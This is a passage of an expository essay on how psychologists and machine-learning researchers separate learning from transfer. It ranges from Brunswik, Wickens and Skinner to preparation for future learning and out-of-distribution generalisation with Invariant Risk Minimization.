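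Of the study's 174 situations, Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the length lay at right angles to the student's line of sight. He used logarithms of the sizes. The student's estimates correlated with the objects' true sizes at about .99 and with retinal size at .73, according to Brunswik's 1955 article. Larger objects usually cast larger images, and in this sample the two sizes correlated at .70, so even if the student had followed object size alone, her estimates should have correlated with retinal size at about .99 × .70, or .69. When Brunswik statistically removed the contribution of retinal size, the correlation with object size was still .98.

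The 59 objects longer than 10 centimetres provide a clearer test, because their object size and retinal size were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .14. The student's estimates still correlated with object size at .95. She did much worse when she tried to judge how large things would be in a photograph, which amounts to judging retinal size. Some of these estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, and their correlations with retinal size were between .57 and .85.

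Some of her estimates may have been well off despite the correlation of .99. The largest object was about 100,000 times as long as the smallest, and over such a range a few estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or four without lowering the correlation much. She was also only one person, although the experimenter made separate estimates and did equally well. Familiarity may have helped too, since most people know roughly how tall a door is without seeing how far away it is.

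Hoffrage and Hertwig point out that any researcher using representative design has to decide which larger set of situations to sample from, and that different sets can lead to different conclusions. A student's ordinary month in Berkeley includes few of the objects that a pilot sees from the air. If what someone has learned is whatever stays constant across situations, then a claim about what they have learned has to specify the situations. The student's correlations hold for the situations she tended to be in.

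### A two-part test

A behaviour has distal focus if it stays the same when proximal variables change but the distal variable doesn't, and changes when the distal variable changes. Neither condition is enough alone. A student who answered "one metre" every time they judged an object's size would meet the first condition. A student who judged size only by the retinal image would often seem to meet the second, because larger objects usually produce larger images.

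In *Determinants of Apparent Visual Size with Distance Variant*, Holway and Boring (1941) separated an object's true size from the size of its image on the retina. They showed people discs of light at distances from 10 to 120 feet, and made each disc larger in proportion to its distance so that all of them cast images of the same size. People then adjusted a disc 10 feet away until it looked as large as the one they were judging. Under ordinary viewing, they set it larger for the more distant discs, roughly in line with the true sizes, which the constant retinal size can't explain.

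With actions, the result has to stay the same, but the muscles that produce it may vary. In 1938 the American psychologist Delos Wickens published a well-known experiment on this, *The Transference of Conditioned Excitation and Conditioned Inhibition from One Muscle Group to the Antagonistic Muscle Group*. People rested a finger on an electrode, palm down, and heard a signal shortly before each shock. They soon began to lift the finger at the signal, using the muscles that straighten it. Wickens then turned the hand over, so that the back of the finger lay on the electrode and straightening it would have pressed it against the metal. At the signal, most people instead bent the finger away from the electrode. This movement used the opposing muscles, and they had never practised it in the experiment.

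The result favours the view that these people had learned to get the finger off the electrode, because a learned contraction of particular muscles should have driven the finger into the electrode once the hand was turned over. On this view, turning the hand over made no relevant difference, and they were only repeating what they had learned. If they had instead learned to contract particular muscles, bending the finger would count as surprising transfer.

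This finding doesn't establish that description, however, because the finger moved upwards both times. People might have learned to raise the finger at the signal, whatever was underneath it, and they would have moved the same way. That would describe the learning by direction in space, which Heider places between muscles and objects when he discusses theories of how animals orient themselves. To separate "up" from "away from the electrode", an experimenter could put the electrode above the finger. People who had learned to avoid the electrode should then move the finger down. Wickens met the first condition for distal focus by changing the muscles and keeping the result, but only a change in the electrode's position relative to the finger would test the second.

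Earlier learning also complicates the experiment. Adults have had years of practice at pulling their hands away from painful things, in every posture. In the laboratory they needed to learn only that the signal meant a shock, and could then have used old skills to avoid it. In that case they had learned a relation between two events rather than a movement or a result. They might also have become jumpy enough to lift the finger at any sound. To rule this out, the experimenter needs another signal that people have learned not to respond to. Wickens's next study, *The simultaneous transfer of conditioned excitation and conditioned inhibition* (1939), deals with the transfer of a trained response and of trained restraint together.

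### Everything distal passes through something proximal

Heider did not think psychologists should describe behaviour by distal variables alone. He called purely distal determination "an absurdity", because it would mean seeing without stimulation of the senses and acting without contracting a muscle. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka made a similar point about vision. If someone could produce the same pattern of excitation on your retinas as a table does, you would see a table even if there were none.

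This limits the second condition of the test. Nobody's behaviour can change with a distal variable if every proximal variable stays the same. Holway and Boring kept retinal size constant, but their observers could still use both eyes and see light from the corridor around the discs. The experimenters then reduced these cues to distance by having observers look with one eye through a small hole and hanging a tunnel of black cloth to cut off stray reflections. The observers' settings came much closer to following retinal size, and they largely lost the ability to follow the size of the object.

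One can defend distal focus against this objection by claiming less for it. The statement that a student's estimates follow object size describes a pattern across many situations, in which information about size and distance reaches her by one route or another. It doesn't imply that the object can affect her without such information. The pattern no longer holds in the black tunnel.

Heider's further objection is harder to answer. Brunswik thought it more important for psychologists to find out what objects an animal can perceive or reach than how it does so. Heider replied that we can never learn from a list of such objects which one an animal perceives at a given moment, or why. If we know only that the student judges object size, we can't predict that she would fail in the tunnel. For that, we need to know which cues she uses. Predicting how far a skill will carry over therefore requires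 the proximal details as well, even if the distal variable gives the best short description of what she has learned.

Heider hoped to combine the two kinds of description as physicists do with fields. One can describe a raindrop by its destination, since nearly every drop eventually reaches the sea, or by the force on it at each point. These descriptions agree because the gravitational field determines both. He thought Gestalt psychology had the concepts for a similar account of behaviour but had not yet used them consistently.

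### The distality problem

Philosophers who study mental content ask what makes a mental state about one thing and not another. A harder version of this question is the distality problem. A creature that responds to an object also responds to the stimuli by which it detects that object. A frog that snaps at flies, for example, also responds to small dark patches moving across its retina, so it is unclear why we should say that its brain represents flies rather than the patches.

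Fred Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) discusses marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this field points downwards as well as north, so it guides them away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill them. One could say that the magnets indicate where there is little oxygen, or only which way the local field points. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up into the oxygen. So their behaviour follows the field, much as the child who had learned to make the latch click would leave a bolted door shut.

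Creatures that can detect the same thing in several ways are a harder case. Suppose an animal avoids a poisonous plant whether it sees the leaves or smells the flowers. It can't be responding only to the sight, since it also avoids the plant in the dark. But one can still describe it as responding to "this sight or that smell", without mentioning the plant. Wickens's result can be redescribed in the same way. Instead of saying that people had learned to get the finger off the electrode, one could say that they straighten it when the palm is down and bend it when the palm is up, and add to this list for each further success.

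Dretske's answer relies on learning. An animal that can form new associations may come to avoid the plant because of a rustling sound that meant nothing to it last year. The stimuli that produce avoidance then change during the animal's life, but they still have the plant in common. Since no fixed list of stimuli describes what the animal responds to over time, the distal description, that it responds to the plant, seems better.

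A critic can lengthen the list to include every stimulus the animal might ever use, but deciding what belongs on it requires referring to the plant. The rustle is included because it comes from the plant, while an equally loud but unrelated rustle is left out. Heider accused Hull of relying on the goal in the same way. A list drawn up before the test without referring to the plant makes no prediction about a new pattern, whereas the distal description makes one that could turn out to be wrong.

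Success with new patterns is therefore good evidence against a fixed list, but weaker evidence against a proximal rule that happens to cover the new patterns too. Tolman and Brunswik assumed that no cue is perfectly reliable, but followers of the perception psychologist James Gibson disagree. According to Remez (2016), they hold that the energy reaching the senses contains patterns specific to particular objects and events. On flat ground, for example, the horizon cuts every upright object at the height of the observer's eyes. If your eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground, it crosses a 3.2-metre gate exactly halfway up, whether the gate is near or far. This proportion is present in the image on the retina, and you could use it to judge the gate's height correctly at any number of new distances. To find out whether you use it, an experimenter would have to create a false horizon.

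Some philosophers would say that no such experiment can settle the matter, because they are asking what a state is about as well as what behaviour it produces. Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that the answer depends on what a perceptual system evolved to do. In her account, evolution favoured responses to patterns of light because these let animals respond to objects, and not the other way round. This gives a principled reason to say that the state is about the object rather than the pattern, but it depends on the system's history, and two animals that behave identically in every test might have different histories.

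To predict what a learner will do next, it is often enough to rule out the likely proximal rules, which depend on the sensory input rather than its source. The most useful tests use new stimuli that share as little as possible with the old ones except their source. A child who has always found the door handle by sight might succeed with a new handle because it looks like the old one. If she finds the handle by touch in the dark, its appearance can't be guiding her hand.

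## Two objections to a fixed line between learning and transfer

The accounts based on similarity and on constancy both try to specify which new situations count as the same as the original one. Some behaviourists thought this unnecessary. They argued that once an experimenter knows how a history of training affects later behaviour, distinguishing learning from transfer explains nothing more. Several education researchers want to keep the distinction, but they think experimenters draw the line in the wrong place by testing people once, without help, on problems that only the experimenter has judged to be alike.

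### Letting the experiment sort the responses

The behaviourist case goes back to Skinner's 1935 paper *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response*. A physiologist who strokes a dog's skin to make its leg bend never makes exactly the same stroke twice, and the leg never bends in quite the same way. Skinner concluded that a reflex must be a relation between a class of stimuli and a class of responses, so nobody can observe a reflex by watching a single occasion. He recalled making this point in a line from *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quoted in 2019.

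An experimenter still has to decide how wide each class should be. Skinner proposed trying out definitions and keeping the one that gives orderly results. Suppose a rat has stopped getting food for pressing a lever, and presses it 40, 30, 22 and 16 times in four successive periods. Each count is roughly three-quarters of the one before. If the experimenter counted only presses with the left paw, the figures might be 12, 19, 5 and 11, because the rat changes paws for reasons unrelated to the food. The narrower definition is more exact but hides the pattern, so by Skinner's test the response is pressing the lever with either paw.

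Skinner did not think experimenters were free to choose these classes. In a passage from *Cumulative Record*, Chapter 34, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he writes of "natural lines of fracture" along which behaviour and environment break. In a second Foundation extract, he gives the general rule that no property can define a class until an experiment has demonstrated its reality, which he thought excluded many everyday terms for behaviour. In a third, he says that someone who relies on such terms will run into trouble when another experimenter repeats the work with "another set of private defining properties".

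On this approach, researchers don't need to decide in advance whether a rat that learned to press with its left paw and now uses its right is repeating what it learned or transferring it. If left-paw and right-paw presses can replace each other without disturbing the curve, they are the same response. Heider complained that Skinner had included a distal object, the lever, in his definition, but Skinner could answer that the experiment had put it there.

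### Kendler's blind alley

By the 1940s, American psychologists were arguing over what a rat acquires when it learns a maze. Goodman (2021) describes the two main views in *Place vs. Response Learning*. Hull and his allies thought the rat forms connections between stimuli and responses, so that the sight of a junction comes to produce a turn. Tolman thought the rat learns how the parts of the maze are related and forms expectations about what leads to what.

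Howard Kendler argued in 1952 that the question "What is learned?" was a theoretical blind alley. Psychologists observe what they did to a rat, such as how often it ran the maze and how long it went without food, and what the rat does afterwards, not a habit or a mental map. In Kendler's view, "habit" and "map" are shorthand for relations between the two. A theorist may picture a habit or map as wiring or a street plan, and the picture may suggest good experiments, but it isn't part of what the term means. If two theories predict the same behaviour under all conditions, there is no further fact about which one describes what the rat really learned.

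Skinner had applied similar reasoning to the reflex. According to *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, he concluded as a graduate student that the term "reflex" had no scientific meaning apart from the experimental operations that define it, and he credited the method to the physicist Percy Bridgman, among others.

Kendler's argument works well against disputes in which neither side can name a result that would count against its view, but less well when the theories predict different behaviour. Tolman's rats could take shortcuts they had never practised, which a theorist who thought of a map would expect but one who thought of a chain of turns would not. Kendler could say that this was simply a new fact about behaviour, but people had looked for it because of the question he dismissed. Goodman's review links learning a place and learning a turn to different brain regions, so research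 on the rat's brain has also given the question an answer.

### A definition without transfer

De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, in *What is learning?* (2013), offer the most careful version of the behaviourist position, although they don't object to theories about the mind. They begin with problems in the usual definitions. If learning is any change in behaviour due to experience, then jumping at a loud bang counts as learning. If it is a lasting change inside the organism, researchers have to detect a change they can't yet describe, and they usually end up looking at behaviour again.

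Their own definition has three parts: a change in behaviour, a regularity in the organism's environment, and a causal relation between them. Behaviour includes any observable response, including salivation, electrical activity in the brain and conscious thoughts, which only the thinker observes. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus or one act at one moment. A sound that occurs ten times is a regularity, and so is a single pairing of a sound and a shock, but a lone bang is not. "Cause" here means only that the behaviour depends on the regularity, as an experimenter could show by changing the regularity alone.

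*Latent learning*, which has no visible effect when it happens, looks like a counterexample. Tolman and Charles Honzik reported the standard demonstration in 1930. Hungry rats ran a maze full of blind alleys once a day. Rats that always found food at the end made steadily fewer errors, and rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. They had apparently learned the layout while wandering without a reward. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, published in 1938, Tolman wrote that he did not see how Edwin Guthrie's theory, which explained learning as conditioned responses, would ever explain such results.

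To apply the definition to the third group, an observer starts with the change in behaviour, which is the sudden drop in errors on day 12. The observer then proposes a regularity that caused the drop, which is that each alley led to the next in the same way throughout days 1 to 10. To check this, the observer can feed newcomers once in the same maze. If they keep making many errors, the earlier days made the difference. Those days are over by the time the errors drop, but a cause in the sense of De Houwer and colleagues need not be present when its effect appears.

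To explain why little happened before day 11, De Houwer and colleagues ask under what conditions a regularity affects behaviour. They compare this to a rat that has more food than it can eat when it first presses a lever and gets a pellet. The rat may not press more often that day, but may do so later, when it is hungry. The experience with the lever still causes the increase, and hunger determines when it occurs.

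De Houwer and colleagues hold that we can claim that learning has taken place only after observing a change at least once. The awkward consequence is that nobody could say a rat that left the experiment on day 10 had learned the maze, even though other rats with exactly the same experience went on to show that they had. Defenders of the definition could look for a change in the rat's brain activity, which they count as behaviour. They could also infer from the other rats what this one would have done. But a claim about what a rat would have done is a claim about what it was able to do, which brings back the sort of hidden change they wanted to leave out.

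This scheme does not need a separate category for transfer. In the usual terms, the third group showed transfer because the empty maze and the maze with food are different situations. For De Houwer and colleagues, the drop in errors is learning because a regularity caused it. They would also count an effect in another maze or ten years later as learning, for the same reason, and would treat how far the effect reaches as a further fact about it.

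De Houwer and colleagues also use the term *moderated learning* for the effect of learning on further learning, where one regularity changes how another affects behaviour. For example, an experimenter exposes an animal to a tone paired with a light, and then to the light paired with a shock. If the animal then fears the tone, which never came before a shock, the pairing of tone and light has affected its behaviour only because of the later pairing of light and shock. They apply the same idea to instructions. The sentences "a light will be followed by a shock" and "a light will not be followed by a shock" both pair the word "light" with the word "shock", but have very different effects because listeners have a long history of learning language.

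The definition doesn't refer to any particular mechanism, so researchers can use it for very different learners. *Machine Psychology* (2024) adopts it for a computer reasoning system, and defines operant conditioning as a change in the system's behaviour due to regularities between that behaviour and stimuli.

### When is it the same regularity?

The definition avoids asking whether two situations are the same, but identifying a "regularity" still requires an answer. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex later disappears. De Houwer and colleagues would call the disappearance learning if repeated touching caused it, but not if the brain simply matured. They suggest that varying how often babies' palms are touched could, in principle, reveal the cause. But somebody has to decide which touches count as repetitions of the same stimulus. A finger, a rattle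 and the edge of a blanket all touch the palm differently. If they are three different stimuli, a baby who has been touched once by each has experienced no repetition.

The rule excluding single events depends just as much on how events are described. Two bangs from the same door might be one stimulus occurring twice or two different stimuli. Even a single bang occurs together with the light and smell of the room. Two stimuli occurring together at one moment already count as a regularity, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude almost nothing.

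De Houwer and colleagues partly accept this. They describe a claim about learning as a hypothesis that is shaped by the observer's history and that others can dispute. Experiments can decide between such hypotheses. If a dog begins to salivate at a light that comes before food, the cause may be the pairing or merely the repeated food. To find out which, an experimenter can give a second dog as many lights and as much food, but at unrelated times. This test separates two regularities the experimenter has already described, but it can't determine which lights to count as the same light.

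Skinner's method can help here because it tests the descriptions themselves. But *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) brings out a limit of the method. A lever restricts what a rat sees and feels whenever it presses, so an experimenter never studies the response apart from particular stimuli. Some researchers tried to avoid this by having rats push a single vertical rod to the left or right, but the rat's surroundings still look different on each side. A smooth curve therefore shows only that left-paw and right-paw presses count as the same response at this lever. Finding out whether pressing a second lever in another cage is also the same response requires another experiment, which most psychologists would call a transfer test.

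The behaviourists are therefore right that nobody needs to draw the line in advance. But they still need to find out where each class of responses ends, which requires changing the situation.

### Tests that allow people to learn

In most transfer experiments, people learn one thing and then face a new problem alone. Bransford and Schwartz call this *sequestered problem solving*, because experimenters keep people from consulting books or colleagues or trying again, much as a court keeps a jury from outside information. Under the accompanying theory, *direct application*, transfer means using earlier learning on the new problem straight away. Bransford and Schwartz propose also measuring *preparation for future learning*, which is how well earlier experience helps someone learn when information is available.

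They compare this to hiring a new teacher. The employer expects her to learn from the class, and perhaps to ask a colleague to watch her teach, but not to know everything on the first day. The delay can matter even for a narrow skill. Singley and Anderson studied people who already knew one text editor and were learning another, and found much more transfer on the second day than on the first.

Bransford and Schwartz's best-known illustration is a study they did with Kay Burgess and Sean Brophy. They asked fifth graders and college students, none of whom had studied the subject, to write a statewide plan for saving bald eagles. Both groups wrote inadequate plans. The college students spelled better, but none of them saw that young eagles might become attached to the humans who fed them, or that the birds would need tall towers to get to know their future territory. By the standard of direct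 application, the college students' extra years of education had not helped them.

The researchers also asked both groups what they would want to find out before making a plan. The children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they like to eat. The college students asked what type of ecosystem supports eagles, whether other animals would have to recover first, and whether today's threats were like the original ones. Bransford and Schwartz infer that the students' earlier education had prepared them to learn about eagles.

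Better questions would probably lead to better research, but the study doesn't show this directly, because nobody went on to learn about eagles. The college students were also about ten years older than the children, so general maturity or wider reading could explain their questions just as well as biology lessons could.

In an experiment published in 1998, Schwartz and Bransford measured the later learning itself. Some college students studying theories of memory summarised a textbook chapter that described several experiments and explained the results. Others received simplified data from the same experiments, without the explanation, and had to find the important patterns. Both groups then heard a lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. All three groups then read about a new experiment and predicted its results.

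| First activity | Second activity | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the chapter | Lecture | Much worse than analysis plus lecture |
| Analyse the data | Lecture | Best |
| Analyse the data | Analyse the data again | Very poor |

The students who had analysed the data and then heard the lecture did best by a wide margin. The analysis seems to have made the lecture more useful. Practice at reading data can't explain the result, since the third group had more of it and did very badly. The lecture alone can't explain it either, because the students who had written summaries heard it too. A test straight after the analysis would have missed this benefit and might have made the analysis look like a waste of time.

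It is less clear which activities prepare people best. Schwartz and Moore had students try to invent a formula for how spread out a set of numbers is, using pairs of sets such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. Their formulas were usually faulty, but afterwards they could judge the strengths and weaknesses of unfamiliar formulas better than students who had learned the standard one from the start. TIE, a publication for international schools, describes research in which studying worked solutions generally prepared learners better than inventing their own. Learners who failed to invent a suitable solution learned less, and some may have clung to their mistakes. Both sides judge an activity by the learning that follows it, as Bransford and Schwartz recommend.

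### Whose similarities count?

Bransford and Schwartz change when and how people take the test, but the experimenter still chooses the new problem and the right answer. The mathematics education researcher Joanne Lobato objects to this as well. In her account of *actor-oriented transfer*, set out in the early 2000s, the researcher asks which similarities students themselves construct between the new situation and what they did before, rather than whether they see the similarity that an expert sees.

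Lobato came to this view through her own teaching experiment on slope, which is the vertical rise of a line divided by its horizontal run. Her students could find the slope of a staircase or a line on a graph, but fewer than half could find the slope of a playground slide. By the usual standard, most had failed to transfer. But when she looked at their reasoning, she found that the lessons had influenced it a good deal. Some students, using what they remembered of staircases, looked for a stair shape with a part that goes up and a part that goes across, and wrongly took the flat platform at the top of the slide as the run.

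This is more useful to a teacher than a score. A student who has forgotten the formula needs to hear it again, while one who thinks the run must be a visible flat surface needs to work with slopes that don't have one.

The anthropologist Jean Lave went further in *Cognition in Practice* (1988). She and her colleagues followed adults in southern California around supermarkets as they worked out which product was the better buy. The shoppers got about 98% of the calculations right, but averaged only 59% on a written arithmetic test. Those with more schooling tended to score higher on the test, but not to do better arithmetic in the shop. In a related study, a man on a diet had to measure out three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. He filled a cup two-thirds full, tipped the cheese onto a board, patted it into a circle, cut a cross in it and took away one quarter. He never multiplied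 the fractions, which would have given him half a cup.

Comparing the supermarket figures with the test scores is not quite fair, because shoppers can give up on a difficult calculation or choose the cheaper brand without one, whereas test-takers have to answer the questions they are given. But Lave's team also gave people best-buy problems at home, where they could not select only the easy ones, and they still got about 93% right, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

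Lave criticised the whole idea of transfer. She argued that researchers treat knowledge as a set of tools that people acquire at school and carry unchanged to other places. Researchers then pose a problem with one approved solution and record a failure when people don't use the right tool. In daily life, people partly create the problem themselves and use the shelves, the packets or the cheese to solve it. She thought researchers should study how people act in each setting and stop treating school arithmetic as the standard for all of them.

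This is a good argument against using a school test to measure how well adults reason about quantities, but a weaker one against transfer. Lave's shoppers could read prices and knew that 80 is less than 90, and many of them had presumably learned some of this at school. They used this knowledge in the supermarket, but it is so ordinary that comparing test scores doesn't reveal it.

### Is transfer now too easy to find?

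Detterman, who defined transfer as the repetition of a behaviour in a new situation, wrote in 1993 that researchers who claimed to find it did so only "by the most generous of criteria". His complaint applies with more force to the later proposals. If an experimenter may count better questions, faster learning the next day or even a mistaken comparison with a staircase, almost any effect of past experience will count as transfer. Teachers can't use a theory of transfer to find out which lessons work if no result would count as a failure.

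Bransford and Schwartz reply that repeating an old behaviour is often wrong. In an experiment by Abraham Luchins, people learned a complicated way of measuring water with jars and kept using it when a simple method would have worked. Learning to drop a method can be a better result than repeating it. Bransford and Schwartz also say that direct application still matters, and they reject the excuse "I'm teaching for future learning so I don't worry about mastery". The claim that an activity is good *preparation* compares it with another activity, and the memory experiment shows that such a claim can fail, since summarising the chapter prepared students poorly. Their eagle study is more open to Detterman's complaint because it ended with the questions students asked.

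Schwartz and Bransford restated their position with David Sears in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (2005), where they distinguish "transferring out" of a situation from "transferring in" to one. Researchers study transferring out by teaching a lesson and looking for its effects on a later problem, and transferring in by looking at what people bring to a situation in which they are about to learn. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears add that the classic definition tends to produce tests that make people "look dumb".

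Lobato replies that actor-oriented transfer answers a different question from the usual one and doesn't replace it. A researcher can report that most students got the slope of the slide wrong and also explain how the students' earlier lessons contributed. She expects the researcher to trace a student's reasoning to particular features of those lessons, not just assume that the past had some influence. This helps, but a determined interviewer can find some connection in most of what students say. A claim that the lessons shaped students' reasoning would be more secure if the researcher also interviewed students who had not taken them, because if those students chose the platform just as often, the staircases would not be the reason.

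Later work has widened the definition again. *Transfer of Learning* (2021), a collection edited by Charles Hohensee and Lobato, includes research on *backward transfer*, the effect of new learning on how people reason about something they learned earlier. For example, lessons on curved graphs may change how a student thinks about straight ones. In this usage, learning can transfer to an earlier situation, so even the order of events isn't enough to distinguish learning from transfer.

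### What the objections share

De Houwer and colleagues come from a very different tradition from Bransford and Schwartz, but both groups refuse to judge learning by a single test straight after it. Tolman and Honzik's experiment has much the same structure as the study of memory lessons. The rats showed little benefit from ten days in a maze without food until they found food there, and the students showed little benefit from analysing data until they heard the lecture. De Houwer and colleagues would count the students' result as moderated learning, since one experience changed the effect of another. Bransford and Schwartz could as easily describe the rats as prepared to learn where the food was.

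The two groups of researchers disagree about whether learning has to be an improvement. Bransford and Schwartz ask which experiences lead to faster or better learning. De Houwer and colleagues also count a change that leaves the learner worse off as learning, provided that a regularity caused it.

De Houwer and colleagues disagree with Lobato about whose view of a situation matters. Suppose a student's lessons on staircases lead her to treat the platform of a slide as its run. De Houwer and colleagues can call this learning once they have evidence that the lessons caused it, whether or not she noticed any likeness between a slide and a staircase. Lobato needs to know more, because she wants to find out what likeness the student sees. If the student says the slide reminds her of the stairs but gives the same answer as someone who never had the lessons, Lobato has some evidence of transfer,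 while an experimenter who recorded only the answers would have none.

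## The training distribution as the dividing line in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually classify generalisation by where the cases come from, rather than by the similarities a learner sees or how an experimenter describes the tasks. If the training cases are a random sample from a training distribution, P, success on further cases from P is ordinary generalisation, even if each of them looks new. Success on cases from any other distribution, Q, is out-of-distribution generalisation.

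### Error under each distribution

The *expected error* of a trained system f under P, written R_P(f), is its average error over all the cases P could produce, weighted by their probabilities. R_Q(f) is the same average under Q. The training error, R_train(f), is the average over the cases in the training sample. The error under Q then splits into three parts:

R_Q(f) = R_train(f) + [R_P(f) − R_train(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

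The first bracket is the finite-sample gap, which arises because a system partly fits chance features of its sample. The second is the effect of moving from P to Q.

Suppose a robot learns to open doors from 200 examples in a town where 90% of doors have lever handles and 10% have round knobs. After training, it fails on 8 of the 200 examples, or 4%. Across all the town's doors, it fails on 2% of levers and 40% of knobs, so its expected error under P is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. If the robot moves to a building where 30% of doors have levers and 70% have knobs, its expected error rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 40%, or 28.6%. This consists of 4 percentage points of training error, 1.8 points of finite-sample gap and 22.8 points from the change of distribution.

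The owner could have measured the 1.8 points in advance by testing the robot on doors kept out of its training. A test on 1,000 new doors in the town would usually estimate the expected error to within about one and a half points. But the owner could not have worked out the 22.8 points from any number of doors in the town without also knowing the mix of handles in the old building.

The last term can also be negative, because a new distribution can be easier than the training distribution. In a building where every door has a lever, the robot would fail on only 2% of doors, a smaller share than in the town where it trained.

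### What can change between P and Q

Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), classifies shifts by what stays the same. In *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs X change, but the right answer Y to each input doesn't. The robot's move was a covariate shift, since a knob opens the same way in both places.

In *label shift*, the answers become more or less common, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. Suppose 90% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If 10 patients in 100 have flu, 9 of them will have a fever, and so will 9 of the other 90, so a patient with a fever has a 50% chance of having flu. If an epidemic raises the number with flu to 50 in 100, 45 of them will have a fever, but only 5 of the others will, so the chance rises to 90%. Flu causes fever as often as it did before, but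 a system that learned the first figure will underestimate the chance that a patient with a fever has flu.

In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and answers changes. The old building's handles might look like those in the town but have to be lifted. More practice in the town would then make the robot fail more consistently in the old building.

Zhao warns that giving a change one of these names does not guarantee that the name fits. Someone who calls a change covariate shift, and corrects for it accordingly, is assuming that the right answers have stayed the same, and needs a reason to believe this.

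### Why no method works for every Q

Such a reason is provably necessary. Suppose a fifth of the doors in a new building have a blank metal plate instead of a handle, and the robot never saw a plate in training. These doors all slide left in one possible version of the building and right in another. The training was the same in either case, so the robot will do the same thing at a given door in both versions and be wrong in at least one. It must therefore fail on at least half of the plates in one of the versions, which is at least 10% of all the doors. Zhao generalises this argument to any learning method that sees only cases from P. If P never produces some inputs and nothing restricts the right answers to them, training provides no basis for favouring one answer over another.

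A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how training and use are related. Shepard's theory of generalisation assumed that things with the same consequence lie close together. For systems that sort cases into two classes, Zhao presents a well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and his collaborators. The error under Q is at most the sum of three quantities: the error under P, a measure of how differently the two sets of inputs are distributed, and the lowest combined error that a single rule can achieve under P and Q. If these are 5%, 10% and 2%, the error under Q is at most 17%.

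The difference between the inputs can be estimated from unlabelled examples from Q, but calculating the combined error of the best rule requires correct answers from Q, so in practice the user has to assume that one rule can serve both places. No single rule can do so if plates slide left in the training building and right in the new one. Some recent methods instead compare a batch of unlabelled cases from Q with the training data and reject the batch if the two differ too much.

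### Predicting from what stays the same

One can assume that some relations between inputs and answers hold everywhere, while others vary from place to place. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave this assumption its best-known form in machine learning. The assumption resembles the idea that observers should describe a learned behaviour by what it continues to depend on as conditions change.

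Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a system that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the system learns to label green landscapes as cows, and then mislabels a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs came from two countries and were kept separate, with 80% of the cows standing on grass in one country and 90% in the other. The difference would suggest that grass is an unreliable clue. Arjovsky and colleagues call such separate collections *environments*. Their method looks for a way of describing the data that allows the same classifier, working from that description, to be the best possible in every environment.

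Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce one of the original experiments, on coloured handwritten digits, to two clues about which of two classes a picture belongs to. The digit's shape points to the right class 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour does so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A system that minimises its average error on all the training data will follow colour whenever the two clues disagree, because colour is right 85% of the time overall. In a new environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, this system is wrong 90% of the time.

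An invariant system can't use colour, because the best prediction from colour differs between the two training environments. It relies on shape and is wrong 25% of the time in every environment. In training, a system that relies on colour does better and is wrong only 15% of the time. A system that ignored both clues would also be invariant, so the method is to choose the most accurate invariant system.

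Finding that system exactly is usually too hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a simpler version. It minimises the sum, over all training environments e, of

R_e(f) + λ · s_e²

Here R_e(f) is the error in environment e, and s_e is the rate at which that error changes as we scale all the system's outputs up slightly. If s_e isn't zero, the system could do better in that environment just by scaling all its outputs up or down. The number λ sets how heavily s_e counts.

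A system can pass this check in every environment without being invariant. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time. Colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the new environment. The errors below are half the squared difference between the system's output and the right answer, which is either 1 or −1, so a system that always answered 0 would have an error of 0.50.

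| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three systems choose the same class for every picture, because shape is the stronger clue here, and differ only in how confident they are. The simplified method was meant to reduce dependence on colour, but it left the system's confidence more dependent on colour than ordinary training did.

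Even the exact method needs many different training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features of the data are stable and others vary with the environment. In the linear case, the method finds the stable features only if there are more training environments than varying features. Ten varying features would require at least eleven environments, and photographs vary in far more than ten ways. In the non-linear case, some systems nearly satisfy the method's requirements in training but get almost everything wrong when the correlation between the varying features and the correct answer reverses.

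Results in practice are also mixed. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed the method, reported in 2021 that ordinary training did as well as any specialised method they compared. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found in a case study on language data that invariant training gained little over ordinary training. But *RMBRec* (2026) tried three variants in a recommender system that draws on several kinds of user behaviour, and all three improved it substantially.

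Researchers therefore can't treat invariant training as a general remedy. Zhao regards the simplified version as a heuristic that depends on well-chosen environments. If every country photographed its cows on grass equally often, the grass would look as stable as the cows' shape, and researchers couldn't tell the two apart by any calculation on those photographs.

### A sample does not identify its distribution

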